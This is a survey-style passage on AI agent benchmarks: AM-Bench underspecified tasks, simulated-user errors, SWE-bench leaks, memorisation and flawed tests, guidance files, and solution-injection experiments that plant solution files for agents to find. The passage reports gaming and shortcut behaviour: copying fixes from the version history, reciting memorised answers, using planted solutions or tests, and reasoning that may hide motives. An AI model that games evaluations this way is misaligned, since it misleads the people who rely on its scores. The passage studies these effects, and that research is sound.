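AppWorld-UL sorts gaps by what the agent should ask about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) sorts them by whether the unclear information concerns the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). It adapts 48 tasks from two benchmarks of practical computer work. Each task has one complete version and six others, in which one of the three kinds of information is either ambiguous or missing.

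The correct outcome is the same in all seven versions. The information can change in the request, the guidance, the tool descriptions or what the tools return. Changing the request alone might not be enough, because an agent could recover a missing fact from a tool description.

In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version is a request for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal gives only the file's location. In another task, the agent has to build a sales report. The complete version includes an instruction to use only the authoritative data and describes one tool as the source of that data. The ambiguous version refers to "available task sources", and the tool's description no longer identifies the tool as the authoritative source.

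Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs. They recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the constraints. A run succeeds only if the agent does both.

| Version | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 |
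| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 |

Agents mostly didn't finish their tasks when the goal was unclear. They used the most tokens when the context was unclear, probably because they opened and compared several possible sources. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as before but broke the rules.

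The zero in the last row is weak evidence about the agents. The complete version of one scheduling task forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these are private and not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and encourages the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The grader still counts opening the profiles or packets as a violation, so an agent that follows the request faithfully will fail. The rule exists only in the grader, which the first section described as a defect.

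Asking for the missing goal doesn't help the agent either, because nobody replies and an agent that stops to ask fails the task. The six incomplete versions are therefore closer to no-information baselines than to AppWorld-UL's default condition.

Huang and colleagues estimated what replies might have achieved. Whenever an agent asked for clarification, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. In symbols, the new score is

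(1 − C)J + CF

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is the actual result, and F is the average on the complete version. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 points when constraints were ambiguous or missing. Agents rarely asked what they weren't allowed to do.

The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that an agent does as well when it gets its answer partway through a task as when it has everything from the start, and Laban and colleagues found this to be false for conversations.

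Missing information also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates on the complete tasks, but their average success rates on the incomplete tasks, 17.0% and 13.6%, ranked fourth and fifth of five. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average, 24.8%. Losing points for stopping to ask doesn't seem to explain the GPT models' drop, because the models' average ranking stayed the same in the estimate that rewards asking.

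The harness affected how often agents asked for clarification more than the model did. Agents in NullClaw, one of the four harnesses, asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. NullClaw's average success was 2.3 points below that of Codex, OpenAI's harness, but 6.4 points above it in the estimate.

### When the simulated user makes mistakes

Huang and colleagues left out the simulated user so that differences in its replies couldn't affect the comparison. Including one adds a source of error, because a simulated customer who gives the wrong order number can make a good agent fail.

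Barres and colleagues had annotators read τ²-bench conversations and mark the simulated user's mistakes. They called a mistake critical if it made the task impossible to complete:

| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

With critical errors in 13% of conversations, even a perfect agent would score only about 87% on the airline tasks.

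Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rates in the telecom domain to the customer's phone. Airline and retail customers follow a written description of what they want, which they can misremember or contradict, while a telecom customer asked whether airplane mode is on can check the phone. The drop in overall errors is clear, but the drop in critical errors is less certain because 6% is only three conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. GPT-5.4's score of 100% on these tasks also suggests that critical errors have become rarer, since they would have lowered the score.

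Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by limiting what the simulated user can say. Before each reply, the model playing the user checks whether the agent's question matches one on its list. If it does, the model gives the listed answer in its own words. If not, it tells the agent to decide for itself or ask something else. Unlike simulated users in some other benchmarks, this one doesn't judge the agent's work or decide when the task is finished.

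The team checked 312 of the user's replies and found four wrong, or 1.3%. This is a rate per reply, whereas Barres and colleagues counted conversations. The difference matters less than it seems for AppWorld-UL, because the 312 replies came from 306 tasks, about one each. In a customer-service conversation with ten replies, the same rate would produce at least one error in

1 − 0.987¹⁰ = 0.12

or 12% of conversations. Short exchanges therefore account for some of AppWorld-UL's reliability.

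Laban and colleagues also reviewed several hundred of their conversations. The simulated user or the grading software made errors in fewer than 5% of them, and those errors hurt the model in fewer than 2%, which is far too few to explain a 39% drop.

But a tightly limited user is less realistic. A real customer may well have an opinion on something that isn't on the list, and may volunteer a preference, forget something or change their mind. Laban and colleagues think their own simulation, in which the user eventually supplies every fact, probably makes conversations look easier than they are.

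Even a limited user can affect the score. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as the agent, and it scored 39.2% when GPT-4.1 played the user, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. They consider this variation minimal, and with 516 tasks it could easily be chance. But GPT-5.5 led GLM 5.1 by only 2.9 points in the main results, so the ranking of two agents that close could depend on which model plays the user.

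## SWE-bench: the bug report, the repository and the model's memory

An agent working on SWE-bench gets a bug report and a copy of the code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it never sees. If the report is unclear, the agent can't write back to the person who sent it, as a programmer could.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 of these tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request of about 195 words on average. The project's developers had already resolved the issue with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and had added or changed tests in the same request. SWE-bench uses the code from before the change and keeps the tests for grading. At least one test fails on the old code and must pass after the repair. Other tests, a median of 51 per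 task, check that the repair hasn't broken anything.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example task from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is that Django accepts usernames ending in a line break, because its pattern for valid usernames ends in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines of one file. The average SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, so an agent that doesn't know Django has to search for those two lines.

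### From pasted files to agents that explore

The first SWE-bench runs were prompt-driven. The models couldn't open files or run code, so Jimenez and colleagues pasted the issue and some of the code into the prompt, and the models wrote their repairs in a single response. In one condition, the keyword search method BM25 picked the files. In another, called "oracle", the prompt contained the files that the developers' fix had edited.

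Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks when keyword search chose the files in its prompt and 4.8% when the prompt contained the files that the real fix edited. When the prompt showed only the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, it solved 5.9%. It still failed about 19 tasks in 20 when the prompt pointed to the right place, so finding that place was not its only problem.

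Extra code also hurt performance. Raising the limit on files picked by keyword from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of needed files included in the prompt from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The same thing happened three years later in τ-Knowledge's whole-library condition, with much stronger models.

In 2024, researchers began letting models explore the repository themselves. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) illustrates how SWE-agent, an early harness for this, gives the model commands to search the code, open and edit files, and run programs. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench with a version of GPT-4. In the earlier set-up, GPT-4-Turbo had solved 1.3% when given files picked by keyword, and GPT-4 had solved 3.4% when it saw little more than the lines to edit.

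So a model that had to find the code did better than one that was shown where to make the change. The versions of GPT-4 may differ, but the gap is large. An agent can run its repair, read the error message and try again, which a model given only pasted code can't do. In the benchmarks covered so far, supplying the facts usually raised the score, but those comparisons mostly kept the model's other tools the same, while the 2023 oracle runs supplied the files but no tools.

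By early 2026 the best score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks. Small models had improved too. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, GPT-5-nano solved up to 31% of a sample of 100 Verified tasks with a simple agent harness. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, describes a version of the official leaderboard that gives every model the same small agent, restricted to a command line. SWE-bench had gone from prompt-driven to environment-driven, although it still used the issues, code and tests from 2023.

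### Issues that tell too much or too little

Some issues contain the solution. For *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues read through 251 repairs by SWE-agent with GPT-4. According to the summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), the issue description included the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. The username issue also gives the corrected pattern.

Users do sometimes suggest fixes, so these tasks are realistic, but they are weak tests of whether an agent can diagnose a bug. *MIRAGE-Bench* notes that people who report bugs may misjudge the cause or propose changes that don't address it. An agent that copies whatever the issue suggests will therefore pass some tasks and fail others.

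Other issues leave out information the agent needs. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these omissions by having a language model rewrite the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. They gave the model the original issue, the pull request and the developers' fix, and told it not to give away the solution. It wrote a standard report with steps to reproduce the bug, the expected behaviour and, for new features, a precise specification.

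GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% with the rewritten issues, and the smaller Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the rewritten version slightly easier but fairer. Some of the gain could come from hints, because the model that rewrote the issues had access to the fix. The researchers inspected 138 reports that the same method had produced for a different set of tasks and found no leaked solutions, but a report can hint at the right part of the code without containing a solution.

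The requests that developers send to coding agents can be much vaguer than a GitHub issue. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an engineer at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, contrasts the well-defined problems in many tests with real prompts, where the model "has to infer that the user has a problem". *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) recreates some of this vagueness by giving the requirements of 75 fully specified coding tasks to a simulated user, who introduces the task to the agent and reveals the requirements over a longer session. This moves facts from the instruction to the user, as AppWorld-UL did for shopping and email tasks.

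### Fixes in the version history

Git, which these projects use to track changes, keeps every saved version of the code, each called a *commit*. A repository can therefore contain versions from after the bug was fixed, even when the agent starts from the old files. In 2025, people examining SWE-bench found such versions in some of its repositories. An agent working on the username bug could list the later commits, find the one about line breaks and copy the two-line fix.

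This is a leak, because no developer fixing the bug at the time could have read those commits. It's also hard to see in the results, since a copied repair passes the tests just as an original one does. The agent may not even be trying to cheat. Programmers often look through the history to see why a line is there, and the fix may simply turn up. (The next section covers experiments that plant solutions on purpose.)

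Deleting the later commits solves the problem. For their own benchmark, Gloaguen and colleagues removed the entire history, along with the links to online copies of the code. That is safer, but it also removes older commits that a real developer could have used.

The agents Gloaguen and colleagues tested could still search the web, where the original pull requests are public. The researchers checked the runs by hand and found no agent that had looked up the answer. Web access made up less than 1% of tool calls. An agent that has access to the whole repository has less reason to search the web than one working on BrowseComp.

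### What the model remembers

The username fix has been public for years, so a model may have seen it in training. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing scores on older and newer tasks. When given the files that the original fix had edited, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. They found this reassuring, but with scores that low, the comparison could hardly have shown much.

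In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested memory more directly. They gave models only the issue text, without the repository, and asked which file contained the bug. The best models named the right file up to 76% of the time, according to the abstract on the conference's site. In a second test, models saw the issue and the current file and had to reproduce the developers' version of a function.

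A model can name the file without remembering the fix. Someone who knows Django well could guess that username rules are in `validators.py`, and some issues include an error message that names the file. Either way, the model doesn't have to search, so for the many tasks where it can already name the file, SWE-bench gives little information about how well it would search unfamiliar code.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) separates these kinds of knowledge. The researchers give the model the task's ID and a small part of the issue, then gradually reveal the rest, from broad to specific, but never show it the code. They record whether it can name the affected files or functions, explain the logic of the repair, or reproduce lines from the actual fix or tests. Reproducing exact lines is much stronger evidence of memorisation than naming a file.

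OpenAI found this stronger kind of evidence. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task description. Given only the ID of a task that changed a username pattern, Gemini 3 Flash recited the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that the fix had deleted.

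GPT-5 had the fixes while it generated the questions, so the questions could have revealed them. OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. It published examples but did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. Reproducing a fix when pressed for it also doesn't show that a model uses it during an ordinary run.

### Details that only the tests contain

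In one Verified task, the agent must make Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers created as part of their fix and that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can write a correct fix but give its function another name, in which case the import fails before the tests check anything.

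OpenAI found many tasks like this when it audited 138 Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, which is 82 tasks:

| Defect | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
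| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed in a single pull request, but the issue given to the agent describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. But OpenAI calls the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and some agents do pass some of them. An agent can do this by guessing or remembering a function name.

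GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that Django added an option of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. In the terms of the first section, the option's name was missing from I, S₀ and K, and the model supplied it from its weights.

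Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified, and the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the preceding six months. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31, but an effect of that size could account for as much as six months of apparent progress. Memorisation also helps most on the defective tasks, because even a good programmer can't work out the missing detail without having seen the fix.

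Tests can also be too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a repair can break something elsewhere and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* reports that, on average, 7.8% of the passing repairs from three systems on Verified were wrong. Zhu and colleagues (see the first section) cite an estimate that weak tests inflate scores by 2.3% on Verified and 1.6% on Lite.

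### Removing bad tasks or adding the missing facts

One way to deal with a task whose tests require something the issue doesn't mention is to throw it out. OpenAI did this in 2024 to create SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, looking for vague issues and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. The 2026 audit shows that the reviewers missed a lot. Filtering may also have favoured easy tasks, since a small bug is easier to describe completely. In 161 of the 500 tasks, the fix changes only one or two lines.

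The other way is to put the missing facts in the prompt. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,865 larger tasks, where the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. People rewrote each issue as a problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests. If the tests call a new function or class by name, the prompt also has an interface section with its name and location.

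One example comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book ever published. The task is to add Google Books as a backup source for when Amazon has no data on a book. The problem statement explains why this would be useful and what a successful import looks like.

The requirements are much more specific. They name the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file to put it in. The code may use the new source only for 13-digit book numbers, and only if the request has two settings switched on. If Google returns more than one book, the code must log a warning and skip the import. An agent could hardly have guessed the rule about the two settings from the problem statement.

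Deng and colleagues tested two models with and without these additions:

| Model | Full prompt | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two-thirds of their successes. Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to the tests, which reject valid repairs that differ from the expected one. This is surely part of the explanation, but a model with less guidance will also make more real mistakes. The tests reject both, so someone would have to read the rejected repairs to separate the valid ones from the mistakes.

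Cost may also matter. The models in this comparison probably had a limit of $2 per task, which Deng and colleagues used for their detailed analyses. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in their main results and 25.9% with the limit. An agent given only the problem statement has more to work out and may reach the limit sooner.

The additions change what the test measures. Deng and colleagues say that the full prompt tests whether a model can implement a repair from detailed instructions, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. They acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified and call the setting without requirements "potentially interesting".

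The requirements also reduce how much the agent has to search. The Open Library requirements name five files, so the agent knows roughly where to work. SWE-bench Pro is still environment-driven, because the agent has to read the code to learn how its parts work together. But it tests the ability to find the right place in the code less than the size of the repositories suggests.

Deng and colleagues also tried to keep the tasks out of training data. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who builds on the code to share the result. They hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on it. Another 276 tasks come from private code they bought from start-ups. OpenAI's questioning method still found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less often than in Verified, and no model recited a complete fix.

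### After SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other companies to do the same. It said that the tests reject correct repairs and that the models have seen some of the answers. It argued that higher scores increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro until a better benchmark was available. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

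FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, takes a different approach to unstated requirements by assessing whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, would accept the agent's work (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Grading uses hidden tests and a list of criteria that maintainers wrote for each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria include correct behaviour, clean style and following the project's conventions.

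Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) places more emphasis on what the prompt leaves out. Cognition contrasts it with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The agent has to write a faster version of a software library, and the prompt lists what to include and leave out, describes the hidden checks, and gives the required speed-up of 5,000 times. Cognition considers tasks like this good for isolating a model's intelligence. But developers increasingly want to give an agent an informal request and have it work out the rest.

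Some of the new criteria therefore test thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one function and a sister function has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both without being asked. The tests in the SymPy task also covered bugs that the issue didn't mention, but here an agent is meant to be able to find the second bug by reading the code around the first. Cognition says that thoroughness criteria cover only what an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the existing code.

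That rule is sensible, but someone still has to apply it. A maintainer with ten years on a project may think a convention is obvious when it isn't written down anywhere. The convention then exists only in the maintainer's head and in the grader, and the agent can't ask about it. Cognition tries to catch such cases by having people and AI systems review the prompts, solutions and criteria. The developers also spent more than 40 hours on each task.

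A solution that fails any *blocking* criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 have 43% more blocking criteria than those in the original FrontierCode. All eight models that Cognition compared did worse on it than on the version in between, 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
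| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The two leaders may be much better at working out what a user wants, but two other changes could also have widened the gap. The tasks became larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines, and more near-misses score zero under the stricter criteria. Running the same tasks with the maintainers' criteria in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from unstated requirements.

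### Guidance files for agents

Developers can also add facts about their code to the prompt by writing a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the model's input before the model starts work. The file may describe how the folders are organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and AI companies recommend them.

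Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help. None of the SWE-bench Lite projects had one, so the team had each agent generate one, using the command that the agent's developer recommends. They also built CtxBench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had already added such a file. The table shows success rates with no file, with a generated file and with the project developers' file.

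| Model | Lite: none | Lite: generated | CtxBench: none | CtxBench: generated | CtxBench: developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On CtxBench, the developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points and the generated ones lowered it by about 2. Either change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 and p = 0.37). The developers' files beat the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this is weak evidence because it is one of four comparisons. The clearest effect was that the generated files raised cost by 20% on Lite and 23% on CtxBench.

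The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But agents given a description of the project's layout took about as many steps to open a file that needed editing as they did without one, and GPT-5.1 Mini took more. It sometimes searched for the guidance file and reread it, although the text was already in its prompt.

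Much of the information in the generated files was already in the repository. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the rest of the documentation, the generated files raised success rates by 2.7% on average. Putting a fact in the prompt seems to make little difference if the agent would have found it anyway.

On SWE-bench Lite, rewriting the issues raised GPT-5.2's score by almost 14 points, while a generated guidance file lowered it by about two. The rewritten issue states what this particular repair has to do, which may not be clear from the old code. The guidance file mostly describes code that the agent can read for itself.

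A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no improvement in correctness on three Python repositories, though it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. Supplying the context selectively reduced unnecessary runs of the whole test suite, which saves time even if the repair is no better. Both studies used Python projects, and models have already learned Python's tools well. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest testing less common languages next, where a guidance file is more likely to contain information the model lacks.

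## Solution injection: agents that see useful information and do not use it

Some SWE-bench repositories accidentally contained the fix in their version history. In April 2026, researchers deliberately put complete solutions into agents' environments and recorded whether the agents used them, a method they call *solution injection*.

The team modified three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, they put the solution in a file such as `solution.sh` in the agent's starting folder. In AppWorld, where the agent uses apps by typing commands, they added a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

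The experiments measured two rates. The *discovery rate* is the share of runs in which the solution appears in something the agent reads, such as a list of files. The *interaction rate* is the share in which the agent then does something with it, such as opening the file or calling the command.

On Terminal-Bench, the three main models discovered the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but interacted with it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, they discovered it in over 90% of runs and interacted with it in under 7%. The table gives the results for two of these models, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

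| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Success without solution | Success with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
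| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |

Discovery took almost no exploration on AppWorld, because the prompt told agents to list the available commands before doing anything else.

For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, dividing the interaction rate by the discovery rate shows how often it used a solution it had seen: 0.371 / 0.812 = 0.457. The interaction rate is therefore a product of two steps:

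0.812 × 0.457 = 0.371

Out of 100 runs, the agent never saw the solution in about 19, saw it but did not use it in 44, and used it in 37.

In the first section's identity, an agent has found a fact only after reading it, so seeing the file's name does not count. P(found) here is therefore at most 37.1%, not 81.2%.

### How little the scores rose

With the solution available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified.

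The low interaction rate explains most of the shortfall on Terminal-Bench. When the team told gpt-oss-120b to find the solution file and run it, it did so in 95.0% of runs and succeeded in 81.7%. That implies a success rate of about 84% when it uses the file. If it succeeded that often in the 37.1% of ordinary runs where it used the file, and 44.5% of the time in the rest, its overall score would be

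0.371 × 0.84 + 0.629 × 0.445 = 0.59

or 59%, not far above the actual 55.9%.

At most half a point of the 2.6-point gain on AppWorld could have come from the solution, because the agent used it in one run in 200. The rest is probably chance. GLM-4.7's score fell by a point on the same benchmark.

The SWE-bench result is harder to explain, because the agent used the solution in 17.4% of runs but gained only one point. It may have opened the file mostly on tasks it could already solve, or read the solution and then written its own fix.

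So a leak that nearly every agent sees may hardly change the scores. To estimate how much a leak inflates benchmark scores, researchers have to check both whether agents can reach it and how often they use it.

### What changed the behaviour

More reasoning helped a great deal. These are gpt-oss-120b's results on Terminal-Bench at its three reasoning settings, with the last column calculated from the other two:

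| Reasoning | Discovery | Interaction | Interaction after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 11.1% | 18% |
| Medium | 76.0% | 27.9% | 37% |
| High | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |

Agents with fewer tools also used the solution more often. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 17.4% of runs when it had only a command line, and in 11.3% when it also had a file-editing tool. In a second harness, SWE-agent, the rates were 16.0% and 8.4%.

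The team reports that the settings with the most interaction also gave the best scores on the original benchmarks. This is true of the prompts they tried but not of the tools. With SWE-agent, removing the editing tool cut gpt-oss-120b's score on the original SWE-bench Verified from 50.8% to 5.8%.

How often agents used the solution also depended on the tasks they were trained on. The team trained copies of a model from the company Cohere on different kinds of tasks. On AppWorld, a copy trained on varied command-line tasks used the solution in 6.3% of runs, compared with 3.7% for a copy trained only on AppWorld tasks. Over ten attempts, the first copy used it at least once on 41.5% of the tasks and the second on 26.9%. Broader training didn't always help, though. On SWE-bench, a copy trained on software repairs used the solution more often than the one with varied training (21.5% against 14.8%).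 The team also tried three ways of training agents specifically to react to unexpected information, but none raised the interaction rate.

### A sentence in the prompt

The team tested five prompts on Terminal-Bench with gpt-oss-120b. Each of the last four adds instructions to the base prompt:

| Prompt | Interaction | Success with solution | Success on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.1% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
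| Explore first | 29.3% | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Explore first and be curious | 30.1% | 52.6% | 42.4% |
| Explore first and reflect after each step | 30.6% | 53.4% | 42.9% |
| Explore first and investigate every file | 37.1% | 55.9% | 44.5% |

None of these instructions contains a fact about any task. The needed facts stay in S₀ (defined in the first section), but the instruction changes how many of them the agent reads and what it does with them. A prompt can therefore raise the score on an environment-driven benchmark without adding any task information. Such an instruction would have much less effect on a test like NATURAL PLAN, where the prompt already contains every fact the model needs.

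The main Terminal-Bench results come from runs with the last prompt, which told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. The agent still ignored the solution in more than half of the runs where it saw it, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow instructions.

Moving the solution into the prompt had a larger effect. gpt-oss-120b succeeded 76.3% of the time when the task prompt contained the full text of the solution, compared with 55.9% when the solution was in a file.

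Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* that a sentence can also affect which source an agent relies on. They gave agents multiple-choice questions that required running a chemistry simulator, and saved the simulator's long report to a file. GPT-5.2 often skipped the report and read a file it had created itself, which gave the same result with more digits. It then cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. In one question, GPT-5.1 made the same mistake, cutting an acidity of 2.75065 to 2.750 when the correct option was 2.751.

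In a control run, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 83.5% of the time once it had seen the right value. An instruction to answer from the report raised this to 98.8%, while an instruction to round correctly made no difference. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 66.8%, because many runs failed earlier, when the agent set up the simulation.

### Ignoring or avoiding

An agent may leave a file called `solution.sh` alone because using it looks like cheating. If so, a low interaction rate could be a sign of good behaviour.

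The team's file-name tests give some evidence against this, since a neutral name should have raised the interaction rate if the label had been putting agents off. On Terminal-Bench, the team put the solution in a README.md, an ordinary name for a file of instructions, and wrote it as steps with explanatory comments. The interaction rate was 37.5%, almost the same as for `solution.sh`. Splitting the solution between two such files gave 38.3%.

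On SWE-bench, the interaction rate was 8.4% when the file was named "SOLUTION.sh" and 7.0% when it was named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md". This is much weaker evidence, because both names contained the word "solution". The AppWorld command had an equally explicit description, so the neutral name was tested only on the benchmark where agents used the solution most.

The team also used GLM-4.7 to analyze the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution and didn't use it. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On SWE-bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all in over 96% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b stated a preference for its own approach in 4.9% of them, and in another 44.6% it mentioned the solution but included no plan to use it. Written reasoning may leave out the real motive, so the agents could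 still have been avoiding the solution in some of those runs.

In another test, the team interrupted gpt-oss-120b when it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had seen could be relevant to the task. Interaction rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. This suggests the agent had often failed to consider the file, although it may also have taken the question as permission to use it.

Inattention is the better explanation for these older models' behavior on Terminal-Bench, but the explanation for AppWorld is still unclear. A fairer AppWorld test would plant information that a user would obviously want the agent to read, such as a note about a known problem with one of the apps.

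The team calls the missing ability "environmental curiosity". In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "curiosity" should be reserved for systems that predict how their environment will respond and choose actions that improve those predictions, so opening a file would not be enough.

### Newer models

The original experiment covered gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 and the trained copies of Cohere's model. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published both discovery and interaction rates for newer ones.

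The closest study to a replication is *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, in which Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted reference solutions and tests in 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. With no added instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened planted files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. These rates are close to the older models' 37% to 50%, but they count opening the tests as well as the solutions. They also don't distinguish agents that never noticed the files from those that noticed them but didn't open them.

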